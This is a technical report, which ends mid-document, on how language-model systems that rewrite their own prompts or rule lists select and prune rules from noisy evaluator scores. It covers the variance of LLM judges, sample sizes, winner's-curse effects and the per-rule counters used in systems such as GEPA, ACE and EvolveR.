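# Optimising against noisy evaluator scores in language-model systems that rewrite their own rules

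## How a system rewrites its own rules from evaluator scores

The quality of the text a large language model produces depends a good deal on the written instructions in its prompt. People at first wrote and adjusted these instructions by hand, but many systems now do part of that work automatically. They store the instructions as text, score the resulting outputs, and use the scores to keep, drop or rewrite the instructions. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Such systems go by several names (prompt optimisation, agent memory, context engineering, self-improvement), and part of their appeal is that text is easy to change and people can read it.

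In this report, a *rule* is any written instruction that such a system stores, applies and can rewrite, so a whole prompt is a set of rules. An *evaluator* scores the system's outputs. If a task has a known answer, the evaluator can be a few lines of code that compare the output with that answer. For tasks without one, such as judging the clarity of a letter, it is usually another language model acting as a judge. In both cases the score is a proxy for *true quality*, which is how good the outputs are on average over the cases the system will meet. Nobody can observe true quality directly.

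### The loop

An imaginary writing assistant drafts letters and notices for an office. It has 20 rules, including "put the request in the first sentence", "keep sentences under 25 words" and "close with a friendly line". A second language model scores every draft from 1 to 10.

When a request arrives, the assistant picks out the rules that seem to fit, say six of the 20, and adds them to the prompt. The model writes a draft. The evaluator receives the request and the draft and returns a score of 7, perhaps with a comment that the date only appears in the third paragraph. Each of the six rules has now had one *application*, meaning one use in producing a scored output.

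The 7 rates the whole draft, but the assistant needs to know how each rule affected it. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, call this the credit-assignment problem and compare three ways of handling it. The first is to change one part of the instructions at a time and score again, which limits the risk of attributing a change in score to the wrong part. But this is slow, and some changes have no visible effect until another part improves. In their early trials it worked no better than the alternatives. The second fits a statistical model that predicts the score of a combination of instructions from the combinations already tried. The third shows a language model the past instructions with their scores and relies on it to infer which ones mattered. The writing assistant uses a cruder method than any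 of these, crediting the 7 to all six rules and keeping a running average for each.

Next comes the rewriting. A language model receives the current rules, some drafts with their scores and comments, and an instruction to improve the rules. The version now in use is the *incumbent*, and each proposed rewrite is a *candidate*. To decide between them, the assistant runs both on a *selection set*, a collection of cases whose scores determine which version survives. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, subtract the incumbent's score from the candidate's on each case and average the differences. For candidate $k$ and a selection set of $n$ cases, the measured gain is

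$$G_k = \frac{(a_{k,1} - b_1) + (a_{k,2} - b_2) + \dots + (a_{k,n} - b_n)}{n}$$

where $a_{k,1}$ is the candidate's score on the first case, $b_1$ the incumbent's score on the same case, and so on. The commonest policy, *greedy acceptance*, takes the candidate with the largest measured gain and *commits* it, that is, puts it in the incumbent's place, whenever the gain is above zero. If the assistant tries four candidates on 16 old requests, and the incumbent averages 6.8 while the best candidate averages 7.1, the candidate goes in. It becomes the incumbent for the next round, and most systems then score the next batch of candidates on the same 16 requests.

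### Three decisions

The assistant uses its scores for three different purposes, and an error in the score does different damage in each.

If drafts that follow the rule "close with a friendly line" average 5.9 over eight applications, while drafts in general average 6.8, the assistant may delete the rule. If the rule was a good one, the mistake is hard to discover, because a deleted rule is no longer applied and so produces no new evidence that it helps.

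A low score may also trigger a rewrite. For example, when a draft gets a 4, the system sends the rules behind it to the rewriting model. This by itself uses little more than a model call, provided that the system compares the new rules with the current ones before adopting them. Several well-known systems skip this comparison, so one bad score is enough to change their rules.

The assistant then chooses among rewrites by picking the one with the highest score, rather than by checking a single rule against a fixed threshold. The winning score becomes the level that later candidates have to beat. In the example, this choice is based on 16 paired scores, the decision to retire the rule on eight scores that it shared with other rules, and the trigger on one score.

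### Prompt optimisers

The optimiser GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) follows the loop closely. It starts with a pool containing only the original prompts and scores them on every case in a validation set. In each round it draws a version from the pool, runs it on three training cases, and collects the scores along with any text that the evaluation produces, such as compiler errors or a list of the constraints that the output broke. A language model uses these records to identify which parts of the prompt helped or hurt, then rewrites the prompt. GEPA runs the rewrite on the same three cases. If the average score rises, GEPA adds the rewrite to the pool and scores it on the full validation set; otherwise GEPA discards it. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best validation average. GEPA therefore selects among rewrites twice, first on three cases and then on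 the validation set, which had between 45 and 300 cases in most of the experiments.

GEPA chooses which version to rewrite from those that hold the top score on at least one validation case. It removes any that another version dominates, then samples from the rest in proportion to the number of cases each one leads. With the small model Qwen3 8B, this produced an average gain of 12.4 points over four tasks, compared with 6.1 when Agrawal and colleagues made it always rewrite the current best version. Most of the evaluators were exact checks, such as whether a maths answer was right or whether the system had retrieved the correct documents. One task, PUPA, requires a system to get help from an untrusted outside model without passing on personal information, and its evaluator combined a response-quality score with a leakage score. On separate test cases, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over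 six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, so the loop can find real improvements.

MIPROv2 writes all its candidate instructions before it starts testing them, according to the documentation of DSPy, the software library that contains it. It first runs training examples through the system and keeps the ones with correct outputs as worked demonstrations. A language model then writes candidate instructions from a summary of the data, a summary of the program's code, the demonstrations and a randomly drawn tip such as "be concise". In the search that follows, each trial tests one combination of instructions and demonstrations on a batch of validation cases, 35 by default, and a Bayesian procedure uses the results to pick the next combination. At regular intervals, every five trials by default, MIPROv2 runs the combination with the best average on the full validation set, and it finally returns the one that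 scores best there. Low scores never prompt a new instruction, so the result depends almost entirely on the choice among existing candidates. The user supplies the scoring function, which can be an exact check or a model's rating. Both GEPA and MIPROv2 also use the winning validation score to report progress, but on tasks with exact answers and 16 validation cases, Hu and Tang found that it overstated the real gain by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2.

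### Playbooks and memories

A second family keeps a growing collection of short entries and mostly adds to it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, which maintains a playbook of bullet points, each with a count of how often it has been helpful or harmful. One model call attempts the task and marks which bullets were useful or misleading, another extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into new bullets. Ordinary code merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. ACE does not score the new playbook against the old one before using it. It works bullet by bullet because rewriting the whole memory at once can erase useful content. In one run of an earlier memory method, a model asked to rewrite the entire memory cut it from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122 in a single step, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%,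 below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

ACE depends on feedback from exact checks, which use either correct answers or execution results, such as whether a piece of code ran. On FiNER, a task of labelling items in financial reports, ACE reached 76.7% when it updated its playbook as it went and had access to the correct labels. Without the labels it reached 67.3%, worse than the plain model's 70.7%. But on Formula, a set of financial calculations, ACE without labels still improved on the plain model by 11 points.

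In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), agents carried out tasks on websites and in software repositories, and a language model labelled each attempt a success or a failure without seeing the right answer. The system draws strategies from the attempts labelled successes and warnings from those labelled failures, adds them all to memory without an acceptance test, and retrieves the relevant ones for later tasks. The judge was right 72.7% of the time on a set of shopping tasks. Perfect labels gave the best results, but the agents' success rates hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. One reason may be that a wrong label only adds a few misleading entries to a growing memory, whereas in GEPA a misleading score can decide which version of a prompt is kept.

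### Explicit rule lists

The third family looks most like the writing assistant. An early example is *Failures Pave the Way* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2023), in which a model builds up rules from its mistakes. Whenever the model answers a question wrongly, it receives the correct answer, explains it, and turns the explanation into "if …, then …" rules. The system tries each rule on the question that prompted it and keeps the rule only if the model now answers correctly. This check is exact but covers only one case. A new rule replaces any old one that the model considers identical or contradictory, and once the list passes 100, the system drops the least recently used rules, with no score involved. Without this limit, accuracy on questions about disability in a test of social bias fell from 88.2% to 83.7%.

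*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write rules that a computer can run without one. Most of the rules are text patterns, such as one that finds case numbers in court judgments. The system sets aside part of its labelled data, groups the current rules' failures by type, and asks the model for a patch. The model sees only the training portion. The system keeps a patch if F1 on the set-aside data does not fall, or if precision on that data rises. (Precision is the share of a rule's matches that are correct; F1 combines it with the share of true cases that the rules find.) Because these scores decide which patches are kept, the set-aside data is a selection set, although Kovács and colleagues call it held-out.

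At the end, RuleChef runs each rule alone, records its precision and number of matches, and penalises rules with few matches when ranking them. It then removes each rule in turn and deletes those whose absence does no harm. In a test on personal information with a fixed format, such as dates and case numbers, repeated patching without the acceptance check lowered F1 from 74.2 to 63.2. With the check, F1 reached 83.5. Two runs of one configuration differed by about two points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap that size. The check is exact, but the labels may be wrong. In what its developers call observation mode, RuleChef learns from another model's outputs, so the standard becomes agreement with that model.

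### What a score contains

An exact check on one output can be entirely right and still give an unreliable picture of the rules. With another 16 questions, or another attempt at the same 16, the average would come out differently. A model acting as judge brings variation of its own and may have tastes that have little to do with quality. It helps to write any score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{systematic error} + \text{random error}$$

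*Random error* is the part that changes when someone repeats the measurement by drawing new cases, generating new drafts or running the judge again. *Systematic error* is a consistent preference of the evaluator that is unrelated to true quality. Suppose the assistant's drafts deserve a 6 on average, and the judge habitually adds a point for length. Single scores might run from 5 to 9. The average of 200 scores will be close to 7, and averaging 2,000 would only estimate that 7 more precisely. When the assistant compares incumbent and candidate, the extra point cancels if both get it, but not if the candidate gets it by making the drafts longer.

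Random error can be reduced by averaging over more cases, more applications of each rule, or repeated scores from the judge. Because averaging does not remove systematic error, finding it requires a standard from outside the evaluator, such as human ratings or a check that does not share the evaluator's bias.

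## Why a model's scores vary, and when averaging removes the variation

The writing assistant's incumbent rules averaged 6.8 on its 16 old requests, but the same rules might average 6.4 or 7.2 if the test were repeated with new requests, drafts and judge's scores. Each of these three sources adds random error, which shrinks at a different rate for each. Having the judge score the same drafts again takes the least compute, but it reduces only the error from the judge's scores.

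### Cases, outputs and scores

Suppose that requests differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, that drafts for the same request differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.8, and that the judge's scores for the same draft also have a standard deviation of 0.8. Squaring these gives three variances, $V_c = 1.00$ for cases, $V_o = 0.64$ for outputs and $V_j = 0.64$ for the judge. If the assistant takes $n$ cases, writes $m$ outputs for each and has the judge score every output $r$ times, the variance of the overall mean is

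$$\frac{V_c}{n} + \frac{V_o}{nm} + \frac{V_j}{nmr}$$

Each variance is divided by the number of independent draws behind it. Scoring one draft five times gives five draws of the judge's noise, but only one draw of the draft and one of the request. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *CyclicJudge* for several judges that each score every output once, whereas here $r$ counts repeated scores from a single judge.

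With four requests, one draft each and one score per draft, the variance of the mean score is 2.28/4 = 0.57, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.75. Scoring each draft five times lowers the standard error only to 0.66, and even unlimited scoring would lower it only to 0.64. Using eight requests, with one draft and one score each, lowers it to 0.53 and takes eight drafts and eight scores instead of four drafts and twenty scores.

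The invented figures are close to measured ones. Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test for chat models, and had the same five models score the answers from 1 to 10. The variance between cases ran from 0.39 to 1.53, depending on the answering model. The variance between repeated answers was 0.27 for the small model Qwen 2.5 7B and roughly zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The remaining variance, between 0.56 and 1.49, combines the judges' random noise with their individual reactions to particular answers. On MindEval, a test of mental-health support in which every case follows the same scheme with a different simulated patient, the variance between cases never exceeded 0.034 on a five-point scale. The right split of a budget therefore depends on the task, although spreading a fixed number of outputs over more cases never increases the variance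 of the average score.

Getting a similar average when the same 16 requests are run again gives no information about the first term, because the requests have not changed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same point about training curves, which plot a model's score on one fixed set of questions as training proceeds. A curve can look smooth even if a different set of questions would have shifted the whole curve.

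The measured gain $G_k$ compares incumbent and candidate on the same cases, so a hard request lowers both scores and its difficulty cancels in the difference. The variance of the gain from case to case replaces $V_c$ and is usually smaller, but the other two terms double because each version has its own drafts and scores. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, mostly on tasks with exact answers, Wang found that after pairing, the noise from generating answers typically exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by 11 percentage points before an unpaired test could distinguish them. Pairing the questions and averaging over many answers to each reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

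Suppose the writing assistant's gain from a rewrite varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.3. Testing four requests with one draft per version then gives the estimated gain a standard error of 0.81. Writing five drafts per version for each of those requests cuts the error to 0.39, while testing twenty requests with one draft per version cuts it to 0.36. An office that has run out of old requests can therefore get almost the same precision by writing more drafts for the ones it has.

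### How often a judge disagrees with itself

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much of the variation comes from the judge by having models rescore identical outputs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, took two answers to each of 29 questions and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score every answer 50 times. The scores for a single answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, and this noise made up 45% of all the variance in the scores. The share is high partly because the study used only good answers, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4, so they differed little in quality. When the judges had to pick the better of two answers, 13.6% of verdicts on average went against the same judge's majority. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of these reversals probably come from a preference for the first answer rather than from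 chance.

Three open models did worse in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025). The steadiest of them, Qwen3-32B, judged pairs of chatbot conversations three times and gave the same verdict each time in 61.3% of cases. Newer judges seem steadier, though the tasks differ. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five models each judged 500 pairs of chatbot answers three times. All three verdicts matched on 81% of pairs for GPT-6 Luna, 87% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In a spot check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Luna repeated its earlier judgment on 71 of 82 items.

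Perfectly consistent choices between "A", "B" and "tie" can hide considerable variation in a model's underlying judgments. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, used the same Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to score 312 table transcriptions from 0 to 100, three times each. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the transcriptions. The average spread was only 2.6 points, but the largest was 25. Software between the user and the model can also hide noise. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected three replicates of each judgment and at first found no variation, because the service relaying the requests returned stored copies of earlier responses in 99.8% of cases.

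Temperature 0, the setting that makes a model choose its most likely next word instead of sampling, does not guarantee repeatable scores, since Kim's judge varied even at that setting. In Yagubyan's test, it did cut the reversals from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. But repeatable scores aren't necessarily more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had Llama 3.1 spot unfaithful summaries, its accuracy was 58.4% with sampling off, 59.1% in an average single run with sampling, and 61.4% by majority vote over three runs. Temperature 0 appears to fix the judge's error at a single draw, while a majority vote averages over several draws.

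Averaging repeated scores effectively reduces the part of the error that varies from one scoring to the next. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. Real differences between the solutions accounted for about 75% of the variance in single scores, which implies 94% for the mean of five.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each. Differences between repeated scores made up 7.8% of the variance, individual judges' reactions to particular essays made up 14.3%, and differences in judges' overall strictness made up 16.7%. Scoring an essay again with the same judge reduces only the 7.8%, so Sunkavalli says that replication "sharpens a biased estimate". The judge's reaction to a particular essay recurs on every repetition, so in the formula it behaves like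 part of $V_o$, and only new outputs average it out. Neither repeated scoring nor new outputs average out the judge's strictness.

### A new prompt or a new version of the judge

An evaluator is a model plus a scoring prompt, and changing either can shift every score at once. Yagubyan wrote a second judging prompt with the same meaning as the first and tried both on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 comparisons.

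Changing to a new model version can shift scores much more than they vary when one model scores the same essay repeatedly. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and every pair differed by more than chance could explain. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points out of 1,000, while replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. When one model scored the same essay repeatedly, its scores typically differed from their average by about 43 points.

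A uniform shift cancels if the new judge scores both the incumbent and the candidate, but not if a system compares a new score with a stored one. For example, if the provider updates the assistant's judge on a Tuesday and the new version is half a point stricter, rules that the assistant applied mostly before Tuesday will look better than rules it applied mostly afterwards, and a candidate scored on Wednesday will be compared with an incumbent's average from Monday. Scoring the incumbent again alongside the candidate fixes that comparison, but the running averages for individual rules are harder to correct. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest, of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

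### How many cases a small gap needs

Averaging always makes the error smaller, but what matters for a choice between two versions is whether the error is small compared with the gap between them. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions' scores on a single case. Over $n$ cases the measured gap has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. For the better version to come out ahead 95% of the time, the gap has to be about 1.645 standard errors, which gives

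$$\Delta = 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\text{and so}\quad n = \left(\frac{1.645\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The number of cases needed grows as one over the squared gap because the standard error falls only with the square root of $n$. Detecting a gap half as large requires half the standard error, which takes four times as many cases.

With the variances used above, $s$ is about 1.63. A true gap of 0.6 points then needs 20 cases, a gap of 0.3 needs 80, and a gap of 0.15 needs about 320. The assistant's selection set has 16 requests. If a rewrite is truly 0.3 points better, it will outscore the incumbent on that set about 77% of the time, and the other 23% of the time the assistant will keep the worse rules. The calculation assumes the cases are independent. If ten of the 16 requests are near-copies of one reminder letter, the set provides less information than 16 independent requests would.

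### The case for noisy evaluators

The same arithmetic also supports the view that an evaluator that is nearly useless on a single output can still be a good guide to which version is better on average. The fullest statement of this view is Mishler's *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, from TensorZero, a vendor of software for running and improving language-model applications. Mishler tested 25 variants of an agent on each of five tasks. The variants differed in their prompt and underlying model, and each made 50 attempts. Each task has a score that a program can compute, such as whether the agent solved the word puzzle Wordle, and Mishler treated this score as the truth when checking the evaluators.

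| Task | Correlation with the truth, single outputs | Correlation with the truth, variant averages | Pairs in which the evaluator chose the better variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.81 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Wordle | 0.41 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Data extraction (NER) | 0.08 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Data extraction (NDA) | 0.28 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Business management | 0.22 | 0.50 | 64% |

The single-output correlations compare attempts by the same variant, so differences in quality between variants don't raise them. In Wordle, the evaluator was poor at telling which of two attempts went better, but its averages over 50 attempts closely followed the true averages. In every task, it chose the better of two variants more often than chance, though 64% is a modest margin.

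Mishler attaches two conditions. There must be many outputs behind each variant's average, and the evaluator must not favour the worse variant strongly enough to reverse the order. The second follows from writing each score as truth plus error and averaging:

$$\text{expected measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (\text{mean error for A} - \text{mean error for B})$$

If the true gap is 0.3 and the judge overrates the worse version by 0.2 points, the measured gap shrinks to 0.1 on average, and the assistant needs nine times as many cases to detect it as reliably. If the judge overrates the worse version by 0.4, that version scores 0.1 higher on average, so extra cases make the assistant more likely to choose it. With the variances above, the chance of choosing the better version falls from about 40% on 16 cases to 14% on 320.

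Some features of the test make it easier than choosing between an incumbent and a rewrite of one rule. Variants that run on different models probably differ more than two wordings of the same prompt. In a discussion of search engines, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that a high correlation is easier to reach when the systems vary widely, and that it does not show that a judge can separate close competitors. The Wordle result fits this, with a correlation of 0.96 but a wrong choice in 13% of pairs, presumably the closest ones. Mishler also computed the evaluator's averages and the true averages from the same attempts, so the test shows that the evaluator's noise averages out, but not that the chosen variant would win on fresh cases. Finally, a language model designed the evaluators with access to training data that contained the true scores, and the owner of a letter-writing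 assistant would not have such scores.

Independent evidence supports the claim for some judges but not others. Han and Kim registered their hypotheses in advance and had five judges decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous systems. The judges' agreement with individual votes was low (a median of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put 22 of 23 pairs of systems in the same order as the voters, and for those 22 pairs, 25 verdicts were enough to get the order right at least 95% of the time. Eight of the pairs needed 50 or more human votes to reach the same reliability. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven of them. On 16 of the 23 pairs, it did not settle on the voters' order at any sample size tried, up to 100 verdicts.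 The voters' preferences are not the same as true quality, but the contrast between judges shows how much the second condition matters. Luna's verdicts alone would not have revealed the problem.

Whole models are also easy to rank. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) found the same order in repeated samples of 1,000 to 4,000 questions, and similar rankings from three different judges. Anand used 350,000 judgments to estimate how far a judge's view of a particular system departs from other judges' views, after accounting for the judge's general strictness. With only one judge, adding cases does not remove this departure from the comparison. On a scale from 0 to 5, a single judge scoring 30 cases could reliably detect differences of 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the test, and unlimited cases would have lowered that range only to 0.40 to 1.09. The median improvement among 60 that Anand collected from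 published papers was 0.28, below all of these thresholds. Anand's panel of nine judges included a deliberately weak one, and these results improve when the panel is limited to current models.

A judge's departures from other judges almost disappeared when it compared two answers directly instead of scoring each by itself. However, whichever system came first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so each pair has to be judged in both orders. Direct comparison looks better for a system that only needs to know whether a candidate beats the incumbent. But judges can still share a consistent preference, such as for length or polish, and comparing them with one another would never expose it.

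Kim's experiment shows what happens when the first condition fails. A model transcribed a table from an image and then revised its transcription seven times, and the judge's scores decided which of the eight versions to keep. Every choice therefore rested on single outputs for a single case. An exact measure of accuracy, hidden from the judge, showed that better versions often existed among the eight. But none of the selection methods Kim tried, including direct comparison and a required margin of improvement, beat keeping the first version on both collections of tables. When the judge rescored the versions of 39 tables, the same versions scored highest all three times for only 41% of the tables. The average for a rule with eight applications draws on more outputs than each of Kim's choices did, but far fewer than the 50 attempts for each of Mishler's variants.

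## What a few applications can show about a rule

A rewrite of the whole rule set is tested separately on 16 old requests. The decision to keep or retire a single rule usually depends on the scores it has collected in ordinary use, and it rarely has many. The writing assistant applies six of its 20 rules to each draft, so after 13 drafts the typical rule has been applied about four times.

### Small counts and extreme averages

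With the variances used so far, a single draft's score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points and an average of four scores has a standard error of 0.75. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.75 × √2 = 1.06. If one rule is truly 0.5 points better than another, the gap is less than half a standard error, and the worse rule will have the higher average about 32% of the time. For the gap to reach two standard errors, the number of applications $n$ behind each rule has to satisfy

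$$0.5 = 2 \times 1.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

which gives $n = 72$. The ranking is then wrong only about 2% of the time, but at six rules per draft the assistant has to write about 240 drafts before its rules average 72 applications each.

A system that retires its worst rule has a harder problem, because it looks at all the averages before it picks one. The lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. So if all 20 rules are equally good and have four applications each, the lowest average will typically be 1.4 points too low and the highest 1.4 points too high, a spread of 2.8 points. The rule "close with a friendly line" averaged 5.9 over eight applications, against 6.8 for drafts in general, but among 20 equally good rules with eight applications each, there is about a 60% chance that at least one falls that far below the average.

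In practice, some rules are applied far more often than others. Suppose that ten of the 20 equally good rules have four applications each and the other ten have 64. The standard errors of their average scores are then 0.75 and 0.19. The lowest average will belong to one of the rarely applied rules about 98% of the time, and so will the highest. A system that deletes the lowest-scoring rules and promotes the highest-scoring ones is therefore acting mostly on the rules it has the least evidence about.

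The imbalance can also reinforce itself. If the assistant prefers high-scoring rules when it picks six for a draft, a new rule with two unlucky scores seldom gets picked again, so its average stays low. If the two scores were lucky, the rule gets picked often, and further scores bring its average back toward its true value. Over time, more rules will have averages below their true values than above them.

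### Companions and cases

These figures assume that every rule has scores of its own. In fact the assistant's 20 averages all come from the same 13 scores, because it credits each draft's score to all six rules behind it. Two rules that always appear together will have identical averages, even if one helps and the other does harm. A rule's average is really a sum of four parts:

$$\text{average} = \text{usual score of its cases} + \text{its own effect} + \text{effects of its companions} + \text{random error}$$

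Suppose the assistant uses the friendly closing mainly in reminders about unpaid bills, which are hard to write well. These reminders average 5.9 with the closing and would average 5.2 without it. The rule raises their average by 0.7 points, but they still score 0.9 below the overall average of 6.8. Even after 200 reminders, the rule's average would stay near 5.9, and the assistant would still be wrong to delete it. Conversely, a useless rule applied only to easy thank-you notes will appear to work well.

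To isolate the rule's effect, the assistant can draft responses to the same requests with and without it, keeping the other rules fixed. Both drafts for a request share its difficulty and the other rules, so the average difference in score estimates what the rule adds on those requests. An effect of 0.5 points reaches two standard errors at about 43 requests, or 86 drafts. The result holds only for the other rules that were present. If the list contains both "keep sentences under 25 words" and "write short sentences", removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would make the drafts worse. After deleting one, the assistant therefore has to test the other again.

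RuleChef can test every rule alone and then test the set with that rule left out, because its text patterns run quickly. Kovács and colleagues measured 0.6 milliseconds per document for a set of learned patterns, against about 1,500 for a prompted language model. A pattern also gives the same output every time, so if the labels are exact, the only random error comes from the choice of documents. Yang and colleagues check a new rule on only one question. This much smaller test gives no information about the three-rule combinations that their system uses to answer later questions.

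A rule may also help with one kind of task and harm another. The agent in *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for individual branches of work, for families of related tasks and for all tasks together, on the principle that a rule needs evidence from several branches before it moves to a wider playbook. For the writing assistant, this would stop a rule that suits reminders from spreading to condolence letters. But it would also split the evidence, so 12 applications spread evenly over three types of letter would leave only four for each.

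### How existing systems keep count

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent with a score for each rule. The agent attempts a set of training tasks. GPT-4 then reads the attempts, either as a failure next to a success on the same task or as a list of successes, and maintains a list of "insights". Each insight starts with an importance count of two. An upvote or an edit adds one, and a downvote subtracts one. An insight is removed when its count reaches zero, so two downvotes are enough to remove a new one.

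ExpeL instructs GPT-4 to upvote an insight that is strongly relevant to the task and to downvote one that contradicts or duplicates another. ExpeL collects all its training attempts before it extracts any insights, so the agent had no insights to follow in those attempts, and the votes do not record how well an insight worked when applied. A high count means GPT-4 repeatedly found the advice relevant, which is some evidence of quality, but a system could not use the count to discover that plausible advice lowers the success rate.

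ACE's helpful and harmful counters come closer, because the model marks bullets that were in its prompt while it worked. The marks still depend on the model's judgment of which bullets mattered, with no comparison to an attempt without them. When ACE builds its playbook from a training set, it can go through the same cases up to five times, so five helpful marks may all come from one case. The reasoning about variance above implies that repeating a case does little to show how well a bullet will work on new cases.

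Zhang and colleagues removed several parts of ACE to see what each contributed, but they did not remove the counters. The nearest evidence comes from two tests on FiNER, the financial labelling task with exact answers. In one, they had a model insert harmful lessons at regular intervals. With a harmful lesson at every fifth step, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% for a clean playbook and 70.7% for the plain model. Accuracy fell below the plain model's, to 66.7%, only when harmful lessons were inserted at every step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ACE can filter out entries with harmful marks, but the test does not show how much of the result came from that filter and how much from good lessons outnumbering bad ones. In the other test, they changed the length at which ACE starts to prune old or little-used entries. Accuracy stayed between 78.3% and 78.6% whether pruning began at 10,000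 tokens or at 100,000.

The most explicit counter is the one that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveR*, attach to short principles for answering factual questions. EvolveR also trains the model's weights, unlike the other systems here, but it manages its principles in much the same way. The agent retrieves three principles each time it searches its memory, and by the end of training it makes about two such searches per question, so up to six principles can lie behind one answer. An exact match with the known answer counts as a success. The system keeps the number of uses and successes for each principle and computes

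$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{uses} + 2}$$

At intervals it deletes every principle with a score below 0.3.

The formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a single use can't produce a score of 0 or 1. But the correction is small. A principle with one success in one use scores 2/3, or 0.67, and outranks a principle with 60 successes in 100 uses, which scores 61/102, or 0.60. A principle with two failures and no successes scores 0.25, which is low enough for deletion. If the agent answers about 40% of questions correctly, an average principle has a 36% chance of failing on both of its first two uses.

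An unused principle also starts with a score of 0.5. Wu and colleagues examined two agents most closely. The larger averaged 42% correct over seven sets of test questions, and the smaller averaged 38%. If success rates during training were similar, an unused principle would score higher than a well-tested one of average quality.

Although noisy, the scores still separated better principles from worse across a large collection. Wu and colleagues sorted 100 principles by hand and found that 82% of those scoring above 0.44 were correct and specific enough to act on, compared with 26% of those scoring between 0.30 and 0.44. Misleading principles made up 8% of the upper group and 24% of the lower one.

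It is less clear whether acting on the counter improves the answers. With a small model, Wu and colleagues tried deletion thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and average accuracy was 26.9%, 27.0%, 26.5% and 27.6%. At 0.9 the system deletes every principle with fewer than eight successes, since even a perfect record needs eight uses to reach that score. The threshold therefore made almost no difference, although the agent did need principles, and accuracy fell to 12.3% when it could no longer retrieve any. Half of the low-scoring principles in the hand-sorted sample were merely vague, and deleting vague advice may gain little because it did little harm.

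Wu and colleagues also conclude from the scores that the agent learned to write better principles, since those from the last quarter of training averaged 0.500, against 0.462 for those from the first quarter. But the agent's own accuracy also rose during training. The late principles were used by a stronger agent, so they could score higher even if their advice was no better. Wu and colleagues add that the late principles had more than 12 uses on average, which they consider enough for stable statistics. That is enough for an average over many principles, but the success rate of a single principle with 12 uses has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

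*Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design, in which an agent that forecasts share prices from charts keeps a full log for each rule instead of a single number. The log records every episode in which a critic model assessed the rule, the conditions at the time, and whether the rule helped or hurt. The critic compares the agent's reasoning when it has the rules with its reasoning when it has none, checking both against the same market outcome. Because this comparison adds or removes all the rules together, the credit for each rule still depends on how the critic interprets the agent's reasoning.

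Cui and colleagues object that when ExpeL edits a rule, it keeps the rule's count and even adds a point, although the earlier evidence concerns the old wording. Their own system proposes a new rule and deactivates the old one instead of editing it, and the old rule's log stays available. Starting each new wording from zero is the right way to count, but a system that rewrites its rules every 50 drafts will then never collect 72 applications for any of them.

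The log can hold more detail than the evidence supports. Cui and colleagues say that an active-or-inactive label hides the difference between a rule that three episodes confirmed and five contradicted, and a rule with the opposite record. But if two rules each help exactly half the time, their records over eight episodes will differ by at least that much in 45% of cases. Cui and colleagues also report that, without their curation process, accumulated experience made forecasts worse than those of the model without rules, while the same experience made them much better with it. The evidence log is only one part of that process, which also resolves conflicts between rules and decides when to apply none.

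### Pulling an average toward the rest

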